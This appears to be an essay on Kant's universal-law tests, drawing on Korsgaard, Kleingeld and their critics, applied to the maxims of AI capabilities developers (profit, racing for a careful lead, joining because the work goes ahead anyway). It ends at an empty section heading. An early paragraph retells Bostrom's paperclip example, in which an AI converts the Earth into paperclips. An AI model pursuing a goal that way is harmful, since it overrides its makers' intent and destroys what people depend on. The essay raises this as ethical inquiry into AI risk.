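# Kant's Contradiction Tests Applied to AI Capabilities Research

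## Kant's two tests and the maxims to be tested

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) devised two contradiction tests for deciding whether a person may act on a given principle. In both, the person imagines a world in which everyone acts on that principle and looks for a contradiction. The principle fails the first test if nobody can conceive of such a world without contradiction, and the second if the world is conceivable but no rational person could consistently want it. Kant tried them on a borrower who lies and a rich man who helps nobody. The tests apply equally to people who build artificial intelligence (AI), who also act on principles and sometimes state them in public.

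Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems able to do more, as distinct from work that makes them safer. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do much of it, and university groups contribute. Their researchers train larger models, look for better training methods and build systems that can carry out longer tasks without help. The line between capabilities and safety work is sometimes hard to draw. In *Debate*, an online exchange on whether it is ethical to work at AI capabilities companies, Lawrence argued that it is not and claimed that safety work done there is likely to be capabilities work anyway.

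Some people fear that this research could end in catastrophe, because a system far more capable than its makers might pursue an aim that nobody intended, and nobody could then stop it. *Kantian deontology for AI* (Sanwoolu, 2025) retells the best-known illustration, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Engineers tell an AI system to make as many paperclips as possible, and it does exactly that, converting the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips. A mistake of this kind does more harm the more capable the system is, so the worry is about capabilities research in particular. Other researchers think the danger is remote. Kant's tests cannot settle that dispute, which is largely about facts, because they examine the principle on which the builders act.

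### What a maxim contains

Kant calls the principle a person acts on a "maxim". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, a maxim has the form "I will do A in circumstances C in order to bring about E", where A is a kind of action and E is the end, or purpose. A maxim must include all three parts before the tests can be applied to it.

The circumstances in a maxim determine who does what in the imagined world. The borrower's maxim becomes a law that everyone who is short of money makes lying promises, not a law that everyone makes them all day long. The circumstances must also be ones that sometimes hold and sometimes do not, because they specify when the person would act. If Jane Smith's maxim begins "If I am Jane Smith", that clause adds nothing, because she always has that name.

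Christine Korsgaard argues in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law* (1985) that a maxim should include the purpose of the action. On her account, Kant's formula tests whether a person's reason for acting is sufficient, so it cannot be applied to a maxim that leaves out the reason. She discusses Paul Dietrichson's example of a mother who resolves to kill her baby if it weighs less than six pounds at birth. Korsgaard denies that this is a properly formed maxim, because a low birth weight is not recognizable as a reason for killing anyone. She substitutes a resolution to kill children who cry at night more than average, in order to get enough sleep. This is just as monstrous, but it includes a purpose, so one can ask whether that purpose could still be achieved if everybody acted in the same way.

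### The two tests at work

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant put the tests into a single rule, the formula of universal law, which requires acting only on a maxim that one can at the same time will as a universal law. He restated the rule in terms of a law of nature and used that version for his examples. The philosophers Onora O'Neill and John Rawls treat the rule as a procedure, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in four steps. First, one states the maxim. Second, one imagines a universalized world, in which it is a law of nature that every rational agent in the stated circumstances acts as the maxim prescribes. Third, one asks whether the maxim is conceivable in that world. Fourth, if it is, one asks whether one could rationally will to act on it there.

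Kant's borrower needs money. He knows that he will never be able to repay a loan and that nobody will lend to him unless he firmly promises to repay. His maxim is to get money, when he needs it, by making a promise that he cannot keep. In the universalized world, everybody in need of money makes such promises. Lenders know this, since they would do the same in his position, so they laugh at him. The plan fails at the third step because it depends on a practice of taking people at their word, and the law he is trying to will makes that practice impossible. He has to imagine a world that contains his promise and also contains no promises at all. This is a contradiction in conception, so the procedure stops there.

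The borrower's maxim is coherent on its own, and people often tell this lie successfully. The contradiction arises only when he wills both the lie and the universal law. Kant thought that wrongdoers half recognize this. He observed that they want the opposite rule to hold for everyone else while they make an exception for themselves. He also wrote that the law would make both the promise and its purpose impossible, and commentators disagree over where the contradiction lies.

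In the second example, a prosperous man sees other people struggling and asks what concern it is of his. He will take nothing from them and envy them nothing, but he won't contribute to their welfare. Kant allows that a world run on this maxim is conceivable. Human beings could survive in it, and might even do better than in a world where everybody talks warmly of sympathy and cheats when he can. The maxim fails at the fourth step, because the man may sometimes need the help of others, and by willing the law he has deprived himself of any hope of it. The argument depends on two claims that Kant makes elsewhere in the book, that every human being wills his own happiness and that a rational agent who wills an end also wills the necessary means to it. If other people's help is sometimes such a means, the man wills that help should be available and also wills a law under which nobody gives it.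 Kant's commentators call this a contradiction in the will.

The two tests correspond to different kinds of duty. A maxim that fails the first test violates a perfect duty, which requires or rules out a particular kind of act and, in Kant's words, allows no exception "in favour of inclination". Nobody may make a lying promise, however badly he needs the money. A maxim that fails the second test is also forbidden, but it violates an imperfect duty, which requires a person to adopt an end and leaves latitude about how and how much to pursue it. The prosperous man must help others sometimes and to some extent, but he may choose whom and when. Hugo Grotius and Samuel Pufendorf had drawn versions of this distinction before Kant. Kant's two remaining examples concern duties to oneself. In his view, suicide to escape misery fails the first test and neglecting one's talents fails the second.

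The kind of duty a maxim violates depends on which test it fails. Dietrichson thought the second test could rule out the maxim of a mother who kills her child. Korsgaard objects that in the *Groundwork* the second test yields wide duties, which allow latitude, and nobody has latitude over whether to murder children. If the AI developers' maxim fails the first test, they must stop acting on it, and the wrong is of the same kind as the false promise. If it fails only the second, they must give up the maxim and take on some neglected end, perhaps the safety of other people, with latitude in how much to do for it.

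### Why a bad result is not yet a contradiction

Kant's tests differ from asking "What if everybody did that?" and judging that the result would be bad, though the two are easy to confuse. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1861), thought Kant's method came down to that question and judgment. Mill wrote that when Kant tries to derive actual duties from his formula, he fails "almost grotesquely" to show any contradiction, or any logical or physical impossibility, in everyone adopting "the most outrageously immoral rules of conduct". According to Mill, Kant shows only that universal adoption would have consequences nobody would choose. If Mill is right, the formula is a roundabout version of rule utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if it accords with rules whose general adoption would have the best consequences.

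Korsgaard points out that this reading leaves Kant's word "contradiction" with no meaning. A defender could supply one by defining a rational being as one that opposes undesirable consequences, so that it would contradict itself by willing a law that had them. But Kant's larger aim in the *Groundwork* is to prove that a fully rational will is a moral will, and a definition of rationality that already includes moral concern assumes what he set out to prove. Korsgaard concludes that the tests must start from an idea of rational willing that has no moral content.

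This shows what Kant cannot have meant if his project was to succeed. It does not show that his examples work, so Mill could reply that the project fails. The examples themselves have to answer him, and the false promise is a good one. Even if someone thinks a world without loans on trust would be better, with fewer debts and fewer ruined families, the borrower's maxim fails there because he wants a loan and can no longer get one with a false promise. That failure does not depend on whether the world is a good one.

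Mill's charge is stronger against Kant's argument about refusing help, which does look like a warning that the prosperous man would regret the results. Yet Kant did not want the verdict to depend on what a person would put up with. In a footnote on the maxim "do as you would be done by", he remarks that many people would happily go without help from others if this excused them from giving any. The golden rule permits such people to refuse help, while the formula of universal law is supposed to forbid it. It can do so only if every rational agent wills certain things whatever his tastes, and whether the second test escapes Mill's charge depends on that claim.

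A universal race to build powerful AI might be a disaster for everyone without being a contradiction in Kant's sense. A Kantian critic also has to show that the disaster would defeat either the purpose in the developers' own maxim or something that any rational agent must will.

### Three maxims for people who build AI

Most of the literature on Kant and AI is about how a machine could follow Kant's ethics. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, translated the categorical imperative (Kant's supreme moral rule, of which the formula of universal law is one version) into a formal logic of obligation and implemented it in Isabelle/HOL, software that checks proofs. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) takes the formula of universal law as an axiom for artificial agents that reason about right and wrong, and its logic evaluates an action together with its purpose. *Kantian Deontology Meets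 AI Alignment* (2023) applies Kant's ethics to fairness metrics, which measure whether a system treats different groups of people fairly. Sanwoolu traces the question of whether machines could follow Kant back to early work by Thomas Powers. Sanwoolu grants the objection that a machine lacks the free will and autonomy Kant required of a moral agent, but argues that AI systems could still be made to act on universalizable maxims.

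Developers raise no such difficulty, because they are human beings who choose according to principles, and Kant devised his formula for such beings. But hardly anyone has asked what the formula implies for developers.

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *What Deontological Bars?*, comes closer than most. A deontological bar is a moral line that a person will not cross even when crossing it seems likely to do good. Alexander asks which bars exist besides the one against killing, with a dispute within the AI safety movement in mind. One camp wants to work with the "least irresponsible" AI laboratories and help them reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) before their competitors, hoping they will handle it better. The other wants to pause or ban the research.

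His defense of bars has a universal element. On political assassination, he observes that many more people think they are brilliant forecasters than really are, and that the only stable arrangement is for all of them, including the few who are right, to refuse to act on their forecasts. This resembles Kant, but it depends on how often people misjudge, and so on the expected results of a general policy. A rule utilitarian could accept it without appealing to contradiction. Lawrence's case in *Debate* is even further from Kant. He starts from what he calls a "practical utilitarian perspective" and asks whether one more employee at an AI company does more good than harm.

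The arguments in these disputes nevertheless provide maxims for Kant's tests. The three below are reconstructions that put common reasons for doing capabilities research into the form the tests require.

| Name | Wording | Action | Circumstances | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit maxim | "To make a profit, I will advance AI capabilities as fast as I can" | Advancing capabilities at full speed | Unstated: being in a position to do so | Profit |
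| Careful-lead maxim | "Since less careful developers will otherwise lead, I will race, so that a careful developer leads and can use its lead to proceed safely" | Racing | Less careful developers will lead if I do not race | A careful developer leads and has time for precautions |
| No-difference maxim | "Since the work will be done whether or not I join, I will join it for the pay" | Joining the work | The work goes ahead with or without me | Pay |

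The "I" in each maxim is a person, since Kant's tests concern what a person wills. In the profit maxim, it could be an AI company's founder, executive or investor. The maxim doesn't specify any circumstances, so in the universalized world everyone who can advance AI capabilities for money does so at full speed.

The careful-lead maxim belongs to the first of Alexander's camps. A lead is the time by which one developer is ahead of the next, which it could use for precautions such as longer testing before a release. The maxim refers to "a careful developer" rather than a particular company for the same reason that Jane Smith's maxim omits her name.

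The maxim's circumstances are a prediction about rivals, and that prediction may be wrong. Kant allows for this by describing a maxim as a rule that a person sets according to his own condition, which often includes his ignorance. A founder who believes that a reckless competitor is close behind therefore acts on a maxim that contains this belief, even if the competitor has already given up. One reply to Alexander is titled *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, and Kant's maxims already do this.

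The no-difference maxim suits an engineer or researcher with a job offer. Lawrence called the direct effect of a person's work at an AI company "almost certainly net negative" and added that money and social rewards keep people there from thinking clearly. Someone who holds the no-difference maxim denies that her work would have this effect, because she expects that another person would do the same work in her place. The pay remains her reason for taking the job.

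Changing the wording of a maxim can change the verdict. In each case, the wording must state the person's real reason for acting. A founder who races for the money does not adopt the careful-lead maxim by reciting it.

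## What kind of contradiction the first test looks for

Kant did not say whether the contradiction in the borrower's case is that the promise becomes impossible or that it can no longer achieve its purpose. If the action itself must become impossible, the first test rules out lying and cheating but little else. If it is enough that the purpose becomes unattainable, the test may also rule out actions that break no rule, possibly including those of AI developers.

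Korsgaard sorts Kant's commentators by whether they look for a logical, teleological or practical contradiction. She finds language in Kant that supports each reading and thinks he may not have noticed that they differ. The borrower's maxim fails the test on all three readings, for different reasons.

### Three explanations of the false promise

On the logical reading, which Paul Dietrichson, J. Kemp and Allen Wood have defended in various versions, a maxim fails when universal practice would make the action inconceivable. This reading fits Kant's more dramatic phrases, such as his remark that the universal versions of immoral maxims destroy themselves. In the borrower's universalized world, everyone short of money makes a false promise, yet nobody can, because a promise that no lender accepts is not a promise. This impossibility is less strict than that of a married bachelor because it depends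 on how lenders react, and Korsgaard describes it as "something very like" a logical or physical one.

The teleological reading assumes that nature is a system in which instincts, organs and kinds of action have purposes. On the simple version, a maxim fails if universal practice would make one of these less than the best means to its natural purpose. The natural purpose of promising is to create trust and the cooperation that depends on it, and promising would serve that purpose badly if everyone who needed money made false promises. H. J. Paton, the main defender of this reading, had a subtler version. He asked whether a will that aimed at a systematic harmony of human purposes could consistently will the maxim as a law of human nature.

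Korsgaard objects that the person acting may not care about these purposes. She makes the point with Kant's argument against suicide, the best evidence that Kant sometimes reasoned this way. Kant held that self-love exists to preserve life, so a law of ending one's life out of self-love would turn the instinct against its own function. But a man who wants to die can reply that the world may as well do without the instinct and its function, and nothing in his plan commits him to either. Paton admitted a similar gap in his argument about promising, which needs the further assumption that promises, and the confidence they produce, are essential to the harmony of human purposes.

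On the practical reading, which Korsgaard defends, a maxim fails if its action would no longer achieve its stated purpose once everyone acted on it. The test is to imagine that the action is the standard way of getting what the person wants. If lying promises were the standard way of raising cash, the borrower would not get the money. Actions fail the test if they work only because most people act otherwise. The borrower's lie works because most other people's promises are honest, so he is using their honesty for his own ends, which Korsgaard considers one sense of treating them as mere means.

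Kahn (2019) points out in *Defending the traditional interpretations of Kant's Formula of a Law of Nature* that any maxim that fails on the logical reading also fails on the practical one, because nobody can achieve a purpose by an action that nobody can perform. A maxim can fail on the practical reading alone, though, because an action may remain possible but no longer achieve its purpose.

### Conventional and natural actions

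Promising is a practice in the sense John Rawls defined in *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955). It exists because people generally acknowledge and follow certain rules. A practice can survive some violations, as promising does, but if everybody breaks the rules, it no longer serves its standard purpose. People then find another way to achieve that purpose, and the practice goes out of use. In Kant's example, lenders either stop lending or find another way to make sure borrowers repay. Korsgaard calls actions that depend on a practice conventional.

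Killing, by contrast, requires no agreement or general trust, only the laws of nature, and it remains possible however many people do it. Korsgaard calls it a natural action.

Dietrichson's infanticide case illustrates a problem for the logical reading. In Korsgaard's version, a mother kills her child because it cries at night and she wants to sleep. We can imagine a world in which every mother in this situation does the same, and Korsgaard says it could even happen in ours. No practice would collapse and no action would become inconceivable, so on the logical reading the maxim passes the first test.

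Dietrichson therefore fell back on the second test. Korsgaard objects to this with an argument from law, in addition to her objection about latitude. In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant separated duties of justice, which the state may enforce, from duties of virtue, which it cannot, because no law can make a person hold an end. The duty not to murder is enforceable, so Korsgaard infers that it has to come from the first test.

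Some Kantians disagree, arguing that the second test forbids a maxim outright and so can rule out killing for convenience without exception. This is a good answer to the worry about latitude, though it does not by itself explain why the state may punish the killer but not the prosperous man who helps nobody.

### Why a defeated purpose counts as a contradiction

Korsgaard uses Kant's account of hypothetical imperatives to show that a defeated purpose is a contradiction, though it looks more like a disappointment. Hypothetical imperatives are instructions of the form "if you want this end, take these means". Kant calls them analytic, meaning that the first part already contains the second, as "bachelor" contains "unmarried". Someone who wills an end, rather than just wishing for it, sees herself as the cause that will bring it about. She therefore sees herself as using the causal connections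 available to her, and those connections are the means, so in willing the end she already wills the means. If she knows the one necessary means, can take it and has no reason against it, but still is not moved to take it, she is acting as if she both willed the end and did not.

The borrower bases his maxim on the hypothetical imperative "if you want ready cash, make a false promise". In a world where everyone acts on this maxim, the advice is false, because a false promise no longer brings in cash. He relies on the connection between promise and money and, in the same act of will, wills a world without it. Korsgaard regards this as almost decisive. Kant had already described a contradiction in willing rather than believing, and it would be odd if his tests of willing used some other kind.

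The argument also meets her requirement that the tests start from an idea of rationality with no moral content, since even a perfectly selfish person has to take the means to his ends. And it lets her use the same kind of contradiction in both tests. A maxim fails the first if universal practice would defeat the maxim's own purpose, and the second if it would defeat a purpose that belongs to every will. Defenders of the logical reading have to look for a different kind of contradiction in the second test, because Kant says plainly that the maxims that fail it are conceivable.

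### Hegel's deposits and Bradley's poor

In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant discusses a man who is thinking of keeping a deposit left with him. If everyone kept such deposits, nobody would make them. The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel objected in 1803 that this shows only that a world without deposits differs from a world with them, and that there is no contradiction in a world without deposits, or without property. Hegel thought Kant had assumed that deposits and property ought to exist, and that the interesting question was why they should. If that is right, the test is empty, because it condemns people only with the help of values assumed beforehand.

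A defender of the logical reading can answer that the contradiction lies in a man's using the deposit system in a world that has none, not in the world without deposits itself. Korsgaard thinks the practical reading gives a better answer. Kant does not have to assume that people in general want deposits, because the man in the example plans to get rich through the deposit system and so wills that it exist. This reply applies to any maxim, so a critic need not defend an institution if the person acting is relying on it.

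The English philosopher F. H. Bradley thought the test condemned too much. In *Ethical Studies* (1876), he observed that the duty to "succor the poor" presupposes poverty and also aims to abolish it. If everyone gave generously, there would be no poor people left to give to, so by Kant's reasoning charity would be as inconsistent as theft.

On the logical reading, one has to reply that Bradley misstated the maxim. The maxim is to help those who need help, and a person can still hold it in a world where nobody needs help, but has no occasion to act on it. Korsgaard's reply on the practical reading is easier to accept. A person gives to the poor to relieve them, and a world without poverty fulfills that purpose better than any gift could. Universal giving makes the action unnecessary without defeating its purpose.

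### How far the practical reading reaches violence

The practical reading improves on the logical one only if it condemns at least some natural actions. Korsgaard begins with theft, which she places on the border between natural and conventional actions. Property is a convention, but it is hard to imagine a society in which people have no assured use of things, even if only in the way that an employee "owns" an office desk. A thief wants to have a thing available when he wants it. If everyone simply took what they wanted, he could not count on keeping what he stole, so universal theft would defeat his purpose.

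She then imagines someone who is second in line for a job and considers murdering the more successful candidate. Murder would be just as deadly if everyone did it, so the maxim would pass if the purpose were only the rival's death. But the purpose is to get the job, and if everyone killed whoever stood between them and a job they wanted, the murderer would be killed in turn.

Korsgaard argues that universal practice defeats the purpose in the maxim, because a person has to stay alive to have the job. The test would be seriously flawed if the practice defeated only a separate wish to stay alive, since the verdict would then depend on what else the person happened to want. She generalizes the point with Mill's claim in *Utilitarianism* that the value of every good beyond the passing moment depends on security. To want something is to want to be secure in possessing it. Violent methods leave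 everybody insecure when everybody uses them, so they defeat the purposes for which people use them.

Korsgaard also argues that violence as a way of getting things in society often depends on some other method. If everyone cheated on an entrance examination, the school would admit many incompetent people and would soon choose its students some other way. Similarly, in her deliberately silly example, if killing the leading candidate were the usual way to get a job, employers would change how they hired, perhaps by telling nobody who the candidates were. The murderer would still succeed in killing but would no longer get the job.

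McCarty (2017), in *The Contradictions*, objects that by bringing in employment she has turned a natural action into a conventional one. If the maxim is instead to kill anyone who has some natural object that I want, McCarty finds no contradiction in its universal form, only a world he would not like to live in, so the maxim at most fails the second test. This objection counts against the argument about hiring. The security argument is harder to dismiss, because someone who kills for a spring of water presumably means to drink from it next week as well, and in the universalized world he would have to fear being killed for it himself. But it fails when the killer's want is satisfied at once, as when a man kills for a piece of fruit and eats it on the spot.

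Korsgaard concedes a similar limit. Someone who kills for revenge or out of hatred wants an immediate result, not a lasting possession, so insecurity afterwards does not defeat his purpose. She also rejects the reply that the avenger wants to get away with it. That is a separate end, and if the argument depended on it, an avenger who did not mind dying would be doing nothing wrong. Suicide to escape misery raises the same problem, since people could still escape misery this way if everyone did it.

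James Furner tried to find a contradiction in the suicide's maxim by treating the maxim as an indispensable part of a person's moral life. Such a person would have to preserve his capacity for sensation, because he needs it to recognize when life has become unbearable, but suicide destroys that capacity. Kahn replies that the maxim requires only a peaceful and fairly painless death, not the preservation of this capacity.

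Korsgaard holds that Kant's formula of humanity easily handles the case of the revenge killer. In her view, the first test is better suited to a more common kind of wrongdoer, who makes himself an exception and takes advantage of everyone else's restraint. It works badly when the purpose itself is disordered, or when someone else has already done wrong, as with the murderer who asks where his victim is hiding.

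### Harmless maxims that fail and bad ones that pass

The practical reading also seems to condemn people who do no harm. In a stock example, a woman decides to play tennis at ten on Sunday mornings because the courts will not be crowded then. If everyone with the same wish came then, the courts would be full and her purpose would fail. Her plan works only because it is exceptional, so Korsgaard's criterion forbids it, yet she deceives nobody and takes nothing that belongs to others.

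One could repair the maxim by adding a condition, so that the tennis player plays at ten only as long as few others do. Barbara Herman and Allen Wood have objected to this kind of repair because a free rider can use it too, by dodging the train fare only as long as most passengers pay. A more promising approach is to ask why she plays at ten. She wants a free court and would happily play at another hour, so her maxim is to play when the courts are quiet. If everyone adopted it, players would spread themselves over the week and most would get what they wanted. Korsgaard suggests something similar about a person who becomes a doctor to earn a living, which not everyone could do. The more exactly we specify what attracts the person to the work, the closer we come to a reason that the test can handle. But the approach depends on describing the purpose honestly, and it does not help a person who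 wants to be ahead of everyone else.

Kaplan (2005), in *A Critique of the Practical Contradiction Procedure for Testing Maxims*, argues that the practical reading cannot handle a full range of maxims, has no distinct advantage over the other readings and is not internally consistent. He considers a member of the Nazi party who acts to advance his career. A defender of Korsgaard might say that if every member did the same, the competition would ruin his chances. Kaplan replies that it would only make advancement harder, since the careerist has to do his work better than the others but need not be the only one doing it. An AI developer who races could say the same. If Kaplan is right, universal competition does not defeat a competitor's purpose merely by making each competitor less likely to succeed.

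He also thinks that a maxim of deceiving inexperienced customers might still work if everyone acted on it, because new inexperienced customers keep arriving. This case is weaker than the careerist's, because Kant's lenders know that everyone makes false promises, and if customers likewise know that sellers deceive the inexperienced, even first-time buyers will be on guard.

Other critics question whether the test Korsgaard describes is Kant's. Wood argued that Kant offers two arguments against the false promise, and that the one about the borrower's purpose cannot yield a contradiction in conception. On his view, a person who wills an end and also undermines it is confused but still conceivable, and only the impossibility of the promise itself makes the universal law inconceivable. Kaplan grants that Korsgaard's argument from hypothetical imperatives seems to escape this objection, but he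 thinks Wood's point may become useful again if that argument fails. Stapleford (2007), in *On the Contradiction in Conception Test of the Categorical Imperative*, also holds that the logical reading is more faithful to Kant's text. He adds that Korsgaard rejected the teleological reading because she misunderstood how Kant used purposes to rule out immoral maxims.

Korsgaard argued that Kant's texts support all three readings, so we have to choose among them on philosophical grounds. Kahn doubts this method because the texts may not support the readings equally, and closer study might favor one. If it did not, Kahn suggests, we should perhaps admit that we do not know which reading was Kant's. Charity to an author does not require crediting him with the view we find most attractive. This is a fair criticism if we want to know what Kant thought, but it matters less if we want a defensible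 test in his spirit, which is closer to what Korsgaard set out to provide.

In *Moral Health, Moral Prosperity, & Universalization in Kant's Ethics*, Wilson proposes a different standard, on which a maxim must be one that we can regard as a universal law consistent with the integrity and effective exercise of rational agency. He claims that this does better than Korsgaard's reading by her own criteria. It may rule out violence more directly, since killing a person destroys a rational agent whatever the killer's purpose. But the argument then depends heavily on the notion of the integrity of agency, and a Hegelian critic would ask whether that notion brings in a value that the test was meant to do without.

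### Kleingeld's two volitions

A more recent reading focuses on *simultaneously* (or "at the same time"), a word in the formula of universal law that commentators usually leave out. Kleingeld (2017), in *Contradiction and Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, argues that the word is essential because it means we must compare two acts of will. In one, I will the maxim as my own principle of action, and in the other, I will it as a universal law. The maxim is impermissible if willing both would amount to willing something and also willing its opposite, which she calls a volitional self-contradiction. Her simplest illustration is a person who wills that she eat chocolate and also wills that nobody eat chocolate, herself included.

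The borrower is in the same position. He wills to get money by a false promise. If he also wills his maxim as a universal law, he wills a world in which nobody, including him, can get money that way. For support, Kleingeld cites notes, probably from 1764 or 1765, in which Kant says of theft that a person wills from a private perspective what he rejects from a public one.

Korsgaard finds the contradiction within a single act of will, since willing the maxim as a law is already willing the defeat of one's purpose. Kleingeld, replying to the Kant scholar Jens Timmermann, who sides with Korsgaard, places the contradiction between two acts of will. On her account, the defeated purpose produces the contradiction but is not itself the contradiction. She therefore needs only the ordinary notion of contradiction, willing A and not-A, rather than a specifically practical one. Timmermann holds that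 the person must carry the maxim into the imagined world and look for the contradiction there. Kleingeld answers that no one can do this if the world is inconceivable.

Kleingeld is also stricter than Korsgaard about what one may infer from a universal law. Korsgaard describes promising as a practice that dies out when it is violated too often, which sounds like a process that takes time. Kleingeld allows only what follows necessarily and immediately from everyone's acting on the maxim and knowing that everyone does. If two people both know that a promise is empty, they cannot make a real promise, even on the first day the law holds.

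Kahn thinks the new reading adds little, because the logical and practical readings already find their contradiction by placing a person who wills the maxim in a world where it is law. Kahn also argues that if a maxim cannot be a law, nobody can will it as one, with or without the word "simultaneously". Kleingeld (2023), in *A Defense and Development of the Volitional Self-Contradiction Interpretation*, replies with a comparison. A learner who cannot start the engine has failed the driving test, but that does not make the driving test superfluous or starting the engine a separate examination. Kleingeld thus defends her account of what Kant's rule requires, while granting that an inconceivable law is enough to show that the borrower's maxim fails.

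Kleingeld's reading comes even closer to Korsgaard's when applied to the maxim of never helping anybody. Walschots (2023), in *The Volitional Self-Contradiction Interpretation of Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, argues that Kleingeld cannot explain what is wrong with this maxim unless she assumes that every human being wills his own happiness, the kind of essential purpose she had hoped to avoid. Kleingeld (2023) accepts part of this objection and adds a comparison between willing the law and willing the means to one's actual and possible ends, which she says every finite rational being necessarily wills.

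The dispute between Korsgaard and Kleingeld seems unlikely to change a verdict, at least on the first test. Both require that a person could still do what the maxim describes, and achieve its purpose, if everyone acted on it. The logical reading requires less and can be applied to the AI maxims straight away.

### The logical verdict on the AI maxims

Advancing AI capabilities is a natural action in Korsgaard's sense. A company that does it relies on conventions such as contracts, patents and money, but whether a trained system can do more than the last one depends on mathematics and physics. If everybody broke their contracts tomorrow, a better training method would still be better. Universal capabilities research would not destroy any general trust in the way that universal lying destroys trust in promises.

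The profit maxim therefore passes. A world of universal capabilities research is conceivable, since people who fear it describe it in detail. Profit depends on conventions, and people might not make much of it in that world, but the logical reading requires only that the action remain possible.

The careful-lead maxim also passes. Everyone can race, though not everyone can lead, and the maxim requires only that some careful developer come out ahead. Kleingeld makes a related point about games, where a player can try to win and also will that all the other players try. If every careful developer raced, there might be no careless one about to take the lead, and the circumstances named in the maxim would disappear. The answer to Bradley covers this case. A maxim of racing against careless rivals is conceivable even where there are none, just as a maxim of helping the needy is conceivable where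 nobody is in need.

The no-difference maxim needs separate treatment because taking a job is a conventional action, which requires employers, wages and some confidence that each side will keep the bargain. But unlike the borrower, who breaks the rules of promising, the engineer who joins for the pay follows the rules of employment. If everyone who expected the work to go ahead anyway took a job in it, employment would continue as before. Each of them would even have better reason to believe that the work would go ahead without her, since more people would be ready to take her place.

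However, if a company promised to test its systems before release, with no intention of doing so, in order to win regulators' trust, its maxim would fail on the logical reading for the same reason as the borrower's. On this reading, the first test can rule out lies that developers tell about their research, but not the research itself.

A universal law of capabilities research is conceivable even if following it would end in a catastrophe that killed everyone and made further research impossible. Universal killing could also end because no victims were left, and that does not make it inconceivable. Until the catastrophe, people building ever more powerful systems would be doing exactly what their maxim prescribes, whereas the borrower's lie would never work if everyone told it.

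Passing on this reading does little to justify the developers' maxims, because the maxim of a mother who kills her child in order to sleep passes for the same reason. The developers' maxims could also still fail on the practical reading, which requires both that everyone could go on building and that the profit, or the careful developer's lead, would still be attainable.

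## Advancing AI capabilities for profit

On the practical reading, the profit maxim fails if everyone acting on it would defeat its purpose. Competition might eliminate the profit, or a catastrophe might leave nobody alive to benefit from it.

### Who acts for profit

Executives at AI companies rarely give profit as their final aim. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to his employees in May 2025 that OpenAI was not a normal company and never would be. He said its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most kinds of human work) benefits everyone. He expected this to take hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps trillions, so OpenAI would remove its limits on investors' returns and issue ordinary shares. He thought the limits had made sense when a single AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not in a field with many strong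 companies.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar argument two months later in a staff memo that *Wired* obtained. He defended seeking investment from Gulf states, although he disliked the thought of enriching their rulers. He argued that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without the money. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies with a stated public purpose. Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, are ordinary listed companies.

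These statements suggest mixed motives but don't prove them, since someone who cared only about money would also have reason to talk about a mission. In his lectures *What We Could Rationally Will*, Derek Parfit (2002) describes two merchants who both have a policy of never cheating customers, one out of duty and the other to protect his reputation and profits. Parfit says they have the same policy maxim but different deep maxims. Similarly, two executives might both advance AI capabilities as fast as they can, one for the money and the other so that a careful developer leads. Their hiring, fundraising and product releases could look identical until slowing down would serve the mission but cost money.

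Hoesch and Sticker (2021) point out in *Parfit's Mixed Maxim Objection against the Formula of Universal Law Reconsidered* that Kant thought we can never be sure which maxim lies behind an action. A company's speeches and accounts therefore cannot show that a particular executive holds the profit maxim. Investors are a clearer case, because most investment funds exist to earn a return. An executive or investor who would stop if the work were no longer profitable holds the maxim.

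### Whether competition destroys the profit

If every company able to advance AI capabilities for money did so at full speed, their systems would come to resemble one another. Customers could then easily switch, so each company would have to cut its prices. A new model would earn well for a few months, until a rival released a better one, and meanwhile the company would have to pay for the next. If prices fell to the level of costs, the developers would make no profit from their systems.

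This world is much like the actual one. Only a few companies have the computing power, staff and capital to do the most advanced work, and they are already competing to do it. Parfit remarks that Kant always imagines a wrongdoer whose maxim is not yet a universal law, although some maxims already are, because everyone they apply to acts on them. If these companies' leaders act for profit, the profit maxim is close to being such a law, and we can look at how the companies are doing.

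OpenAI lost money in 2025 even though its revenue had grown several-fold in two years. Competition might be the cause, but companies also lose money when they spend heavily on expansion, and investors accept this because they expect a profit later. Alphabet can pay for its AI research from its advertising income, so it might outlast rivals that depend on investors, and it might then earn a great deal. Current losses are therefore weak evidence that nobody could profit in the universalized world.

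It is also unclear how many companies would have to fail before there was a contradiction. Parfit considers a criterion on which it is wrong to act on a maxim if some people's success makes success impossible for others. This would forbid trying to become a doctor, to discover the causes of cancer or to win an Olympic gold medal. He thinks that on Kant's own criterion, a maxim fails if its universal acceptance would make it impossible for anyone to succeed. The profit maxim passes that test if even one company makes money. Parfit also considers a compromise, on which a maxim fails if universal practice would greatly reduce how many people succeed. But that would condemn buying only secondhand books, or a romantic poet's wish to be the only human being in some wilderness.

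Korsgaard's version tests whether the action would still work as a means to the person's purpose, so it doesn't require counting successes. In the universalized world, a false promise gets the borrower nothing, but AI research would still help a company make money, since any company that stopped improving its systems while its rivals continued would lose its customers. Competition therefore makes the profit smaller but the research more necessary to earning it. Kaplan made the same point about the careerist.

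If a thin profit were enough for a contradiction, most ordinary commerce would fail the test. A baker who opens a shop to make a living also faces competition that thins her profit, and her customers benefit from that competition. The test would be even harsher if we took literally Korsgaard's suggestion to imagine the action as the standard way of achieving the purpose. Everyone who wanted a profit would then do AI research, and nobody would grow food or generate electricity. But the baker's maxim would fail too, because a world in which everyone baked would be no better supplied.

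Korsgaard handles the case of a person who becomes a doctor to earn a living by specifying what attracts him to the work. This does not work for a founder who would sell anything profitable. A simpler answer is to include in both the founder's and the baker's maxims the circumstance that they are in a position to do the work. Both maxims then pass, so the argument from competition gives no reason to treat AI research differently from baking.

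### Whether a catastrophe destroys it

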